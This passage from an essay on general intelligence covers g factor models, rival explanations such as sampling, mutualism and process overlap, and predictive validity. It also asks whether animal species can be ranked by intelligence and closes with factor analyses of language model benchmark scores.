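The 4 comes from the tests' own variances, and the 12 comes from the six pairs of tests, each counted twice. A single number for each person therefore accounts for 2.5 of the 4 units of variance, or 62.5 per cent. Four uncorrelated tests would still give a first component with 1 unit, or 25 per cent, so finding a first component is not in itself evidence of a general factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the usual share for human tests at 40 to 60 per cent.

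Factor analysis goes a step further and proposes a source for the scores. In the simplest model,

score = √0.5 × *g* + √0.5 × (something specific to that test)

where *g* and the specific parts are independent and each has a variance of 1. Any two tests have only *g* in common, so they correlate at √0.5 × √0.5 = 0.5, as required. On this model *g* accounts for half of each test's variance, or 2 units out of 4. The principal component had 2.5 because a sum of test scores also includes some of what is specific to each test.

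Real tests depend on *g* to different degrees, and Spearman used this to check his theory. Suppose four tests correlate with *g* at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their correlations with *g*, for example 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 for the first and third. It follows that the correlations must satisfy

*r*₁₃ × *r*₂₄ = *r*₁₄ × *r*₂₃

which here is 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.54 × 0.56. Spearman found that his data came close to this and concluded that a general factor was at work.

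### The same correlations without g

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's conclusion didn't follow from his evidence. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916), Thomson used dice to generate artificial scores and argued that the evidence was as consistent with there being no general ability as with there being one. He later proposed that the mind has a very large number of small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them.

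Suppose there are 1,000 independent elements, so strength in one doesn't predict strength in another. Each test draws on a random 500, and a person's score is the sum of her strengths in those 500. Two tests will share about 250 elements. Their correlation is the shared variance divided by the variance of each test, or 250/500 = 0.5. Four such tests have the same correlations as in the earlier example, so the first principal component again accounts for 62.5 per cent of the variance.

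In general, if two tests draw on proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the elements, their correlation is √(*p*₁*p*₂). This is also the product of one number for each test, √*p*₁ and √*p*₂, so it passes Spearman's check. No element has to contribute to every test. With ten tests that each use a random half of the elements, only about one element in a thousand contributes to all ten, yet every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. *Measuring mental capacity* concludes that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, though they give radically different accounts of how the brain works.

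Tredoux (2025) replies in *A Gaggle of g's* that Thomson only renamed *g*. Thomson claimed that the laws of chance alone would produce the pattern, but he also had to assume a stock of elements that help with whatever problem comes along. Tredoux calls this a reservoir of general intelligence cut into pieces. He is right that chance isn't enough, but the models differ in more than name. *g* is a single thing that two people can have in equal amounts, whereas two people with the same total in Thomson's model might be strong in completely different elements, much as two people can be equally rich when one owns land and the other owns shares.

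### Other explanations of the positive manifold

Spearman thought of *g* as something like mental energy. Others have suggested brain size, working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) or how fast the brain processes information. The fact that nobody can observe *g* directly isn't an objection in itself, since physicists infer energy and chemists infer chemical bonds in a similar way, as Gignac and Szodorai (2024) point out in *Defining intelligence*. The problem is that after a century researchers still don't agree on what *g* is or how it produces test scores.

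*Mutualism* explains the correlations by the way abilities develop. A child who knows more words can follow more explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. In the model of van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, which borrows its mathematics from ecology, each ability *x*ᵢ grows according to

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ/*K*ᵢ

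where the sum runs over all the other abilities *j*. Here *a*ᵢ is the ability's growth rate, *K*ᵢ is the level at which it would stop growing on its own, and *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps it. Growth stops when *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ. Suppose a child's vocabulary and reasoning would each level off at 10 on their own, and each helps the other with a strength of 0.16. They will both reach about 11.9. If her reasoning would have reached 15 on its own, it will reach 17.0 and her vocabulary will reach 12.7, although nothing about her capacity for vocabulary has changed.

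The model assumes that the limits *K* are unrelated to one another, so it contains no general ability. Yet if four abilities all help one another with a strength of 0.16, and their limits vary equally from person to person, every pair correlates at about 0.5, as in the two earlier cases.

*Process overlap theory* is a modern relative of Thomson's model. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, proposed that every test draws on *executive* processes, such as directing attention and ignoring distractions, and on processes specific to one kind of material, such as words or shapes. Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) explain that the executive processes make all tests correlate, while the specific ones make verbal tests correlate especially well with each other. The executive processes also act as bottlenecks. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap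 Theory* explains that one verbal process can make up for another, but verbal skill can't make up for a lapse of attention. In a simplified example, someone loses focus on half the problems and fails those. If she solves 90 per cent of the rest, she solves 45 per cent overall, and perfect verbal skill would raise that only to 50 per cent.

| Explanation | Why tests correlate | What happens if we lastingly improve one specific ability |
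|---|---|---|
| *g* as a real cause | One ability affects every score | Other abilities stay the same |
| Sampling | Tests share many small elements | Tests that use the same elements improve |
| Mutualism | Abilities help one another grow | Other abilities gradually improve a little |
| Process overlap | Tests share executive processes | Tests in the same field may improve, but not others |

### Which explanation does the evidence favour?

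All these models can produce the same correlations at a single time, so to tell them apart researchers have to look at how abilities change. For *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (2017), Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues tested the vocabulary and reasoning of 785 people aged 14 to 25, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. People who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted the results far better than either a *g* model or one in which reasoning helps vocabulary but not the reverse. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) reported the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8.

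These gains could be a statistical illusion. If two teenagers get the same score on a reasoning test, the one with the much better vocabulary is more likely to have had a bad day, because the two abilities tend to go together. She will probably do better next time, even if vocabulary does nothing for reasoning. In *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) raise this kind of doubt about the 2017 study and a newer one of 160 Chinese schoolchildren. They simulated data with the same correlations as the newer study and analysed them in five ways. One analysis suggested that being good at learning raises later reasoning ability, two suggested effects in the opposite direction, and one found no effect. The fifth assumed no direct influence between the abilities and still fitted the data very well. This weakens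 the case for mutualism without strengthening the case for *g*, because none of the five analyses shows what produces the correlations.

Another objection to mutualism is that it seems to predict weak correlations between abilities in small children, because the abilities have had little time to improve one another. The psychologist Gilles Gignac, however, found a stable *g* factor from about age three. Van der Maas and Kan dispute that the model predicts weak correlations at that age.

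Education is a more direct test, since schools deliberately improve particular abilities. According to *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, current evidence is against schooling acting directly on *g*, if *g* is an underlying trait. That fits both the view that *g* is a fixed cause that schools can't change and mutualism, in which there is no *g* for schools to act on. To tell these apart, researchers would have to find out whether improvement in one ability later spreads to others. Under mutualism, in the example with four abilities, a programme that raised one of them by 11 points should eventually raise each of the others by nearly 3. In practice, such transfer is often weak and limited to related abilities. But a mutualism model with more abilities requires a weaker effect between each pair, so only a large and long study could rule it out.

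The best experimental evidence for process overlap comes from giving people two tasks at once. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports that people got worse at choosing the missing piece of a pattern when a second task occupied their executive control, but not when it only took up memory for sounds or images. This shows that one kind of puzzle depends on executive control, but not that executive control produces the correlations among all the other tests. A believer in *g* could also reply that *g* is executive control. The sampling, mutualism and process overlap models remain serious rivals to *g*, and more than one of them may be partly right.

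### Differences between people and what is inside them

Even perfect statistical evidence that *g* describes differences between people would not show what is inside any one person. Borsboom and colleagues (2009), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, give a hypothetical example. Coffee might make every person more anxious, while people who drink a lot of it are less anxious than others, perhaps because anxious people avoid it. The relation between coffee and anxiety would then be negative across people but positive within each person.

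Borsboom and colleagues also compare *g* to the sportiness of cars. Sporty cars tend to have more cylinders and fewer seats, so the word sums up real differences and helps predict other things about a car. But a mechanic who takes the engine apart will find a fuel pump and a cooling system, and no part that supplies sportiness. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, one of *g*'s best-known defenders, agreed that nobody could have discovered *g* by studying a single person, because it reflects differences between people. But Borsboom and colleagues point out that in a series of interviews he spoke of an individual's *g* as helping to cause that person's later success at work.

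Peter Molenaar and his colleagues simulated people whose performance varied over time in quite different ways. A single factor caused all the variation in some of these people, and as many as four factors caused it in others. When the researchers analysed differences between the people in the usual way, one factor was enough to describe them all.

Real people also differ from the group pattern. For *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (2020), Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues gave 101 young adults nine tasks on about 100 days. They compared the correlations across people with the correlations across each person's good and bad days, using a measure that is 0 when two sets of correlations are identical. For scale, the correlations across people differed by 0.80 from a theoretical pattern with three unrelated abilities, and by 11.36 from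 one with a single ability. The average individual's pattern differed from the correlations across people by 5.90. The general factor was much weaker within people than between them, especially after the researchers removed the effects of practice. With those effects removed, the correlations across people were useless, for almost all the tasks, for predicting whether someone would do better or worse than her own average that day.

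This is strong evidence against inferring how an individual's mind works from group correlations. It is weaker evidence against *g* as a real cause, because a stable cause of differences between people needn't vary from day to day. A car's engine size stays the same, so it can't explain why the car is slower on Tuesday, but it still helps explain why the car is faster than another.

Studies of growth avoid this problem because children's abilities do change. Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structure and Change*, tested children three times at yearly intervals, starting when they were about 6 to 11. The pattern of correlations among the tests hardly changed, but the children who improved across the tests in the first year weren't the same ones who did so in the second. If a single ability drives development, it doesn't seem to do so at a steady pace in any given child.

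### Correlated abilities and independent intelligences

In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone gave 56 tests to 240 students and concluded that there were about seven *primary mental abilities*, including verbal comprehension, number, memory and spatial visualisation. He had rejected Spearman's general factor, *g*, but when he and Thelma Thurstone later tested schoolchildren, they found that the primary abilities were correlated, which is consistent with a general factor.

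Suppose three verbal tests correlate with one another at 0.7, three spatial tests do the same, and each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at 0.4. The first principal component is a general factor that accounts for 60 per cent of the variance. The second accounts for 20 per cent and separates people who are better with words from people who are better with shapes. So there is a large general factor and there are also two distinguishable abilities. We could equally describe the same correlations as two abilities that correlate with each other at 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, and the scores fit both descriptions equally well. We can, however, use the scores to test whether verbal and spatial ability are independent, because if they were, the correlations between verbal and spatial tests would be zero and there would be no general factor.

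Most researchers now use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy that combines Thurstone's abilities with Spearman's *g*. It is named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, who reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results. *Cognitive Abilities and School Achievement* describes its three levels. The lowest contains many narrow skills. The middle contains eight to ten broad abilities, such as *fluid* intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) and *crystallised* intelligence (using what one has learned). The highest is *g*. Researchers can accept the theory without believing that *g* is real, and Horn himself didn't believe it was. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* argues that researchers regularly confuse the *g* they calculate from scores with the *g* that is supposed to cause those scores.

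In 1983 Howard Gardner made the bolder claim that people have several relatively independent intelligences. His list came to include linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal, intrapersonal and naturalistic ones. Part of his evidence was that brain damage can destroy one capacity and spare others, and that some people are brilliant in one field and ordinary in the rest. This shows that a person can be much stronger in one ability than in another, but not that the abilities are usually unrelated. A person can lose an arm and keep both legs, yet arm strength and leg strength are correlated in the population.

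In *Beyond g* (2006), Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested whether Gardner's eight intelligences are independent by giving 200 adults two tests for each. Linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests depended substantially on a general factor. Musical and intrapersonal tests depended on it less, and bodily tests least. Gardner objected that many of the tests required language or logic whatever they were meant to measure, so they were bound to correlate. That is a fair criticism of particular tests, but anyone who makes it needs to produce better tests that don't correlate, and *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* notes that the theory still has little evidence behind it. Even if bodily skill really is independent of the others, correlations can't settle whether we should count it as a separate intelligence or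 as something other than intelligence.

Robert Sternberg distinguishes analytical, creative and practical intelligence, and argues that ordinary tests measure mainly the first. *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann, 1985) reports that five young street vendors in Brazil got 98 per cent of sums right when selling fruit and other goods, but only 37 per cent of the same kind of sums on paper. A school test would have badly underestimated them, which makes Sternberg's view attractive. But they were doing arithmetic in both places, so the study shows that performance depends on the setting rather than that there is a separate practical intelligence.

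In 2003, Nathan Brody reanalysed results from Sternberg's test and found that scores for the three supposed abilities correlated with one another and with ordinary measures of *g*. In the Rainbow Project (2006), Sternberg and his colleagues found that adding creative and practical tests to the SAT, an American college entrance exam, improved predictions of students' first-year grades. This is evidence that the SAT misses something useful, but it doesn't show that the missing part is independent of *g*, because two correlated tests can each improve a prediction.

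### How well does g predict success?

In *Intelligence and Educational Achievement*, Ian Deary and his colleagues (2007) followed more than 70,000 English children. A general factor from tests at age 11 correlated at 0.81 with a general factor from national exam results at 16. If both are normally distributed, about 80 per cent of the children in the top half at 11 were also in the top half at 16. Teachers' marks are harder to predict, partly because they also reflect effort and behaviour. Roth and colleagues (2015) combined studies from many countries in *Intelligence and School Grades* and estimated the correlation between intelligence and marks at 0.54.

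Test scores correlate less strongly with job performance, and psychologists disagree about how much less. For many years the standard estimate was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Paul Sackett and his colleagues lowered it to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), and to 0.22 in 2024, when they used only studies from this century. If the correlation were 0.51, about 67 per cent of people with above-average scores would also be above average at their jobs, compared with 60 per cent if it were 0.31 and 57 per cent if it were 0.22.

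Much of the dispute is about how to account for applicants whom employers never hired. If a firm rejects everyone with a low score, its employees' scores vary less than its applicants' scores, and the correlation between scores and performance among employees will be too small. Researchers therefore adjust it upwards. Sackett's team argues that earlier reviewers adjusted far too much, because most of the studies tested existing employees, whom firms had usually not chosen by a closely related test. In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth (2023) reply that leaving out the adjustment in such studies makes the estimates too low. How well scores would predict performance among all applicants is a question of fact, though it is hard to answer without hiring people at random.

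### Thermometers and price indexes

Even the lowest of these estimates is evidence that the scores carry information about people that doesn't depend on the testers' opinions. If a score expressed only a tester's admiration, it would be unlikely to predict exam results five years later. The information isn't specific to one test, either. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that when many people take two different test batteries, the *g* factors from the two correlate highly.

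But none of this shows that *g* is one thing. Van der Maas and colleagues distinguish two interpretations of a general score. On a *reflective* interpretation, it is like the temperature of a room, which causes the readings on several thermometers to rise together. On a *formative* interpretation, it is like a consumer price index, which rises because bread and fuel cost more but does not cause their prices to rise. *What Is IQ?* takes the formative view and treats IQ as an index of specific abilities.

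An index can predict things very well. Suppose that a job, like each of the four tests in the first example, draws on a random half of Thomson's 1,000 elements. Performance in the job will correlate at 0.5 with each test and at 0.63 with the total score. A model with a real *g* gives the same 0.63, because the calculation uses only the correlations. Agreement between two batteries doesn't distinguish the two models either, because if all the tests correlate at 0.5 with one another, the totals of two separate batteries of ten tests will correlate at 0.91, whatever the reason for the 0.5.

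Someone who takes an *instrumental* view values the scores only for their predictions, and can therefore use them without deciding what causes them. A realist about *g* needs something more, such as a property of the brain that researchers could identify without the tests and that raised performance on all of them when it increased. The realist also can't treat the outcomes that the scores predict as a neutral check on who is intelligent. Studies of work usually measure performance by supervisors' ratings, which are themselves judgements, and somebody has to choose which outcomes matter. A flight school that gives extra weight to spatial tests and a law school that favours verbal ones may rank the same two applicants in opposite orders, and both may be right about who would do better there.

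## Can species be ranked by intelligence?

The flight school and the law school can at least give both applicants the same tests. Anyone comparing a crow with a chimpanzee has to find tests that suit both an animal with a beak and one with hands. They also can't assume that abilities that are correlated in people are also correlated in other animals.

Whether species fall into a single order of intelligence is a separate question from whether individuals of the same species differ along a general factor, so that a mouse that does well at one task tends to do well at others. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) uses *g* for a general factor within a species and *G* for one between species. Evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. Similarly, elephants have bigger hearts and ears than mice, but that doesn't show whether the elephants with the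 biggest hearts have the biggest ears.

### General factors within a species

The best evidence for *g* in animals comes from mice. In the most common test battery, each mouse learns to fear a signal, avoid something unpleasant, find its way through a maze, tell odours apart and navigate in a pool of water. Burkart and colleagues report that a general factor usually accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in scores. The high scorers might just be calmer or fitter, so in 2006 Louis Matzel and his colleagues took 21 other measurements of 43 mice. Neither fear, general activity nor physical ability explained the factor. High scorers did tend to explore more, but in a later experiment anti-anxiety drugs increased exploration without improving scores.

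Studies conflict on whether chimpanzees have a general factor of intelligence. Esther Herrmann and her colleagues analysed the scores of 106 chimpanzees on 15 tasks and found two factors, neither of them general. William Hopkins and his colleagues gave 13 tasks from the same battery to 99 chimpanzees and found a general factor, then found it again when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. Part of the difference is statistical, because Herrmann's team sorted the tasks into domains before the analysis and Hopkins's team didn't. When Hopkins's team applied a standard procedure that makes separate clusters stand out to its own results, the general factor seemed to disappear there too.

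Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, avoided such choices by pooling 555 correlations between pairs of tasks. The average was 0.185, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287, and they consider this relatively weak support for general intelligence. It sounds like a contradiction of the mouse results, but it needn't be. If five tests all correlate at 0.185, the first principal component accounts for

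(1 + 4 × 0.185) / 5 = 0.35

or 35 per cent of the variance, which is in the middle of the range for mice. Five unrelated tests would give 20 per cent, and five human tests that correlate at 0.5 would give 60. So "a general factor explains a third of the variance" and "the correlations are weak" can describe the same scores, and the second description is less likely to mislead.

Noise may partly explain why the correlations are weak. If half the variance in each score is due to distraction and luck, a true correlation of 0.37 will show up as 0.185. In *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, most correlations between pheasants' scores were weak even across similar colour-learning tasks, which suggests that a single task is a poor measure of an animal's ability.

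Some animals may have no general factor at all. Aellen, Burkart and Bshary (2022), in *No evidence for general intelligence in a fish*, caught 80 female cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish, and obtained usable scores on three tasks. The fish had to switch to a newly rewarded plate, swim around a barrier to reach food, and choose between plates by the number of marks on them. All the correlations were close to zero. If that holds up, having a brain doesn't guarantee a general factor. Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf (2023) reanalysed the data with a method that gives every score equal weight, and found a general factor that correlated positively with all the scores. That alone is weak evidence against the original finding, because each score is part of the total. Even three unrelated scores, weighted equally, would each correlate with their total at 1/√3, or about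 0.58. Still, three tasks in one species are limited evidence about fish in general.

Newer studies have mostly found general factors. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons* (2024) reports one in pigeons and names song sparrows as the exception among birds. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (2024) found a common factor in dogs but calls it only a statistical construct until researchers validate it. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) object to Burkart's whole approach on similar grounds, arguing that a pattern in scores isn't a trait that evolution could act on. Thomson had made the same point about human *g*, and it applies more strongly to animals because their tasks may all depend on simple associative learning. The mice with higher *g*, however, were also better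 at working out what a new item meant by ruling out the familiar ones, which is harder to explain by association and so partly answers the objection.

### Putting species in order

Even if every species had its own *g*, that wouldn't mean species could be ranked in one order. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, looked for such an order without testing any animals. They searched over 4,000 articles for reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools and extracting hidden food, and took reports of deception from an earlier collection. They corrected the counts for how much research each species had attracted, since people have watched chimpanzees far more than most lemurs.

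Across 62 species, correlations between the five measures ranged from 0.51 to 0.74, and a single component accounted for 65 per cent of the variance. On this component, where 0 is the average species, apes scored 1.55, Old World monkeys −0.02, New World monkeys −0.26 and prosimians, such as lemurs and lorises, −0.48. Only the apes differed significantly from the rest. Scores also didn't rise consistently with how closely a species is related to humans. Capuchins were among the high scorers, along with macaques, baboons and great apes, although they are New World monkeys and so more distantly related to us than any Old World monkey is.

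Observers may be quicker to report cleverness in an ape than in a lemur, and correcting for the number of articles doesn't remove that bias. But the scores also correlated with brain size and with performance in laboratory learning tests, so they don't reflect only observers' bias. A more serious limit is that the ranking depends on five chosen behaviours. When Reader and colleagues added diet and group size, the main component's share of the variance fell to 47 per cent, and a second component appeared on which species with larger groups and varied diets with more fruit in them scored high. They reasonably regard diet and group size as facts about a species' way of life rather than its cognition. But that is a judgement, as was the choice of the five behaviours, which left out memory for places and recognition of smells.

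The size of the general factor also depends on the range of species sampled. It will be larger in a sample running from lemurs to gorillas than in one of twenty similar monkey species. Federica Amici and her colleagues tested 99 animals from seven species of monkeys and apes on 17 tasks and found no general factor either within or between species. Burkart and colleagues suggest that these species were too alike in *G* for it to show through the noise and each species' own specialities. If so, *G* is least useful for comparing species that have similar levels of it.

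*The comparative science of “self-control”* describes a 2014 study in which Evan MacLean and his colleagues directly tested a wider range of animals, giving two tasks to 567 animals of 36 species. In the *cylinder task*, an animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube and is then given a transparent one. It fails if it reaches straight for the food and hits the wall. In the *A-not-B task*, an animal learns that food is always in one place, then watches someone move it. It fails if it searches the old place. The species with the largest brains did best, and the size of the groups they live in made little difference.

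But MacLean's sample contained few birds. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds do as well on the cylinder task as great apes, whose brains are many times larger, and *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that a small songbird also succeeds. By contrast, a 2025 reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates*, reports that only monkeys and apes did better than chance on the A-not-B task. That result rests on 14 kinds of monkey and ape but only six prosimians, one rodent and three birds, and three kinds of bird are too few to show that birds in general lack self-control.

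### When the order reverses

Parrots will wait longer than most animals for a better reward, which makes them look very self-controlled, but they do much worse than ravens on the cylinder task. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* raises the possibility that the task itself, rather than poor self-control, causes their low scores. A ranking by "self-control" therefore depends on which test we use.

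Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, hides thousands of seeds in autumn and finds them again months later. In 1995 Deborah Olson, Alan Kamil and their colleagues compared it with three species of jay in the laboratory. The nutcrackers were best at remembering where a light had appeared, but not at remembering its colour. If they had better memories in general, or were more willing to work for food, that should have helped them with both.

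In the best-known reversal, a chimpanzee outscored people on a memory test. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa showed a young chimpanzee called Ayumu five numerals scattered over a screen for about a fifth of a second. White squares then covered the numerals, and he had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. He got about 80 per cent of trials right, while university students managed about 40. But Ayumu had practised a great deal and the students hadn't, so the experiment couldn't show which species has the better memory. In a 2009 study by Alan Silberberg and David Kearns, two people who were allowed to practise reached Ayumu's level.

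### What counts as the same task

Species tested on the same apparatus can differ in anatomy as well as practice. In early experiments, gibbons seemed unable to get food by pulling in a string, which other primates do easily. In 1967 Benjamin Beck noticed that the strings lay flat on the floor, where a gibbon's long, hooked fingers can't easily pick them up. He raised the strings, and the gibbons pulled in the food. The original setup had tested the gibbons' grip rather than the reasoning it tested in monkeys.

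Differences in senses and motivation cause similar problems. A test with coloured lights is unfair to an animal that lives by smell, and a frightened or well-fed animal may fail a test it could pass. Deaner et al. (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain general cognition than others*, argue that the problem is manageable among primates, most of which rely on sight and have fairly skilful hands. The problem is much worse when comparing a primate with a fish.

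Experimenters who change the apparatus to suit each animal need some idea of what should stay the same across the tests. Beck could raise the strings because he wanted to know whether gibbons understand that pulling a string moves the food, and grip was irrelevant to that. Researchers can also vary the conditions one at a time. If hungry fish do no better than well-fed ones, hunger probably doesn't explain the difference in performance between fish and rats. This method can rule out particular explanations, but it can never show that a test was equally fair to both species in every respect.

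### Do an ant and a person solve the same problem?

Keeping the problem the same while changing the apparatus makes sense only if two species can face the same problem. Realists think a desert ant and a person face the same problem when they find their way home, while pluralists think the analyst invented the shared problem. Oldenburg and colleagues describe pluralists who add that the ant only follows chemical gradients.

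Desert ants find their way back to the nest by direction and distance. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf let ants walk ten metres from their nest to some food, then glued stilts to the legs of some and shortened the legs of others. On the way back, the ants on stilts went about fifteen metres before they started looking for the nest, and those with shortened legs went about six. The ants were evidently using something like a count of their steps.

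The ants' behaviour also counts against the claim that the analyst invents the problem. An ant on stilts turns back and forth searching for a nest that isn't there, while an ant that reaches its nest goes in and stops searching. So the ant on stilts has failed to get home, and not merely by the experimenters' standards. We can see this without attributing human goals to it.

The pluralist has a stronger case about how we describe the problem. If the problem is keeping track of the way back to a starting point, ants and people both face it. When experimenters lead blindfolded people along two sides of a triangle and ask them to walk straight back to the start, the people often miss. If the problem is choosing between routes before setting out, a person with a map faces it and the ant, as far as these experiments show, doesn't. Both descriptions are true, and we choose between them according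 to what we want to compare. So the realist can say that ants and people share a problem. But the ant's skill at getting home is no evidence that it would be good at anything else, so the realist needs a further argument that this skill brings an animal closer to one universal intelligence.

### In the eye of the beholder?

In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam go further than most pluralists. They think intelligence is a label that people attach to a jumble of separate traits that helped our ancestors survive, rather than something that exists "independently out in the world" to be measured. They argue that we apply the label when someone solves a problem in a way we didn't expect, and withdraw it once the behaviour no longer surprises us.

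Desmond and Haslam are right that surprise often prompts people to call an animal intelligent. *Portia*, a jumping spider, can plan a roundabout route to its prey and follow it after losing sight of the prey, and people who learn this tend to be impressed. But surprise is neither necessary nor sufficient for intelligence. Nobody is surprised when a chess grandmaster beats a beginner, and a lottery win is surprising but takes no intelligence. Desmond and Haslam say that our discovery didn't change what the spiders had been doing. If so, the spider's ability to plan a route is a fact about the spider and doesn't depend on our surprise.

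They also compare intelligence to a rainbow, which appears only to someone standing at the right angle to the sun and the rain. The comparison fits a milder view than theirs. Where a rainbow appears depends on where we stand, but optics determines where it appears from any given position, and a camera in that position will photograph it. Intelligence would then be a matter of fact once we choose a standard, just as which mountain is tallest is a matter of fact once we choose how to measure height.

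Their argument about sea otters is better. In people, skilful tool use goes with counting, planning and self-restraint because these abilities develop together as children grow up. An otter that cracks a shell with a stone may not have the others, though we are tempted to credit it with them. Reader and colleagues' results show that such abilities are related across primates, where species that use tools more also tend to innovate and learn from others more. But this doesn't justify assuming that they are related in otters, still less in spiders or fish.

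### Comparisons we can still make

"Nutcrackers remember the location of a light better than Mexican jays do" is a claim about one ability on one test, and further experiments could prove it wrong. "Apes use tools and invent new behaviour more than lemurs do" is broader, but evidence can still support it. Evidence can't support "Nutcrackers are more intelligent than jays" until someone says which abilities count and how to rank two species when each is better at some of them.

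Comparisons are most reliable between close relatives in similar conditions. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested Sumatran and Bornean orang-utans in zoos, where both had keepers, regular food and similar surroundings. The two species have similar hands and senses, but the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. They were also more cautious and handled things less roughly. An orang-utan that looks before pulling at a box may open it sooner, so even here it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to reasoning and how much to temperament.

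## Do AI systems differ along one dimension or many?

Language models are in some ways easier to compare than orang-utans. Researchers can give hundreds of models exactly the same questions, and no model does badly because it is frightened or physically unable to do the task. Several teams have therefore analysed models' test scores the way psychologists analyse people's, checking whether the models that do well on one test also do well on the others.

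AI systems that do well on one test tend to do well on others, but studies disagree about how many factors are needed to describe the results. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Comprehension accounted for the most variance, 33 per cent. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance.

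Later studies have mostly supported Ilić and Gignac. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one component accounted for 75 per cent of the variance in scores on eight tests in Danish. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that also accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, in the scores of 156 models on ten tests. David Krakauer, in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models. Among the 19 with complete results on five tests, the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, far more than is usual in people.

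The three-factor and one-factor findings are closer than they sound. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which reviews the two studies from 2023, notes that Burnell's comprehension factor correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and at 0.51 with reasoning, so one could add a general factor above all three. Ilić and Gignac found that a single factor fitted their data badly, and they needed a second, weaker one for knowledge, reading and writing.

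### Old models and new ones

A large first component can appear even when the tests have nothing to do with one another. Suppose that among models released in the same year, scores on each of five tests have a standard deviation of 5 points, and a high score on one test is no guide to the others. Now pool last year's models, which average 40 on every test, with an equal number of this year's, which average 80. Each test has a variance of 5² = 25 within the years and 20² = 400 between them. Any two tests share the 400, so they correlate at 400/425 = 0.94, and the first component accounts for

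(1 + 4 × 0.94) / 5 = 0.95

or 95 per cent of the variance. Within either year it would account for only 20 per cent.

The new models in this example are better at everything, so the component reflects a real difference. But that difference may not have a single cause. A phone from 2025 has a better camera, screen and battery than one from 2010 because manufacturers worked on all three, and no single part explains all the improvements. AI companies likewise train their models on overlapping collections of text and try to raise their scores on the same public tests. Ilić and Gignac thought "achievement" might describe their general factor better than "intelligence".

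Mixing small and large models has the same effect as mixing old and new ones. The usual measure of size is the number of parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. Burnell's comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of that number. In Ilić and Gignac's much larger sample, size explained about 25 per cent of the differences between models' scores on the general factor.

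Krakauer checked how much of his result was due to the models' release dates. He fitted a straight line to the scores on each test over time, subtracted what the line predicted for each model's release date, and analysed what was left. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so steady improvement over time doesn't account for most of it. Model size might account for more, since companies often release small and large models at about the same time.

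### What happens among the leading models?

If this year's models were only 5 points better than last year's, instead of 40, the tests in the example would correlate at 0.2 and the first component would account for 36 per cent of the variance. So we should expect a weaker general factor among models of similar quality, as among similar species of monkey. Tests can also become too easy. When every leading model scores about 95 per cent, many of the remaining differences may be due to luck or badly written questions.

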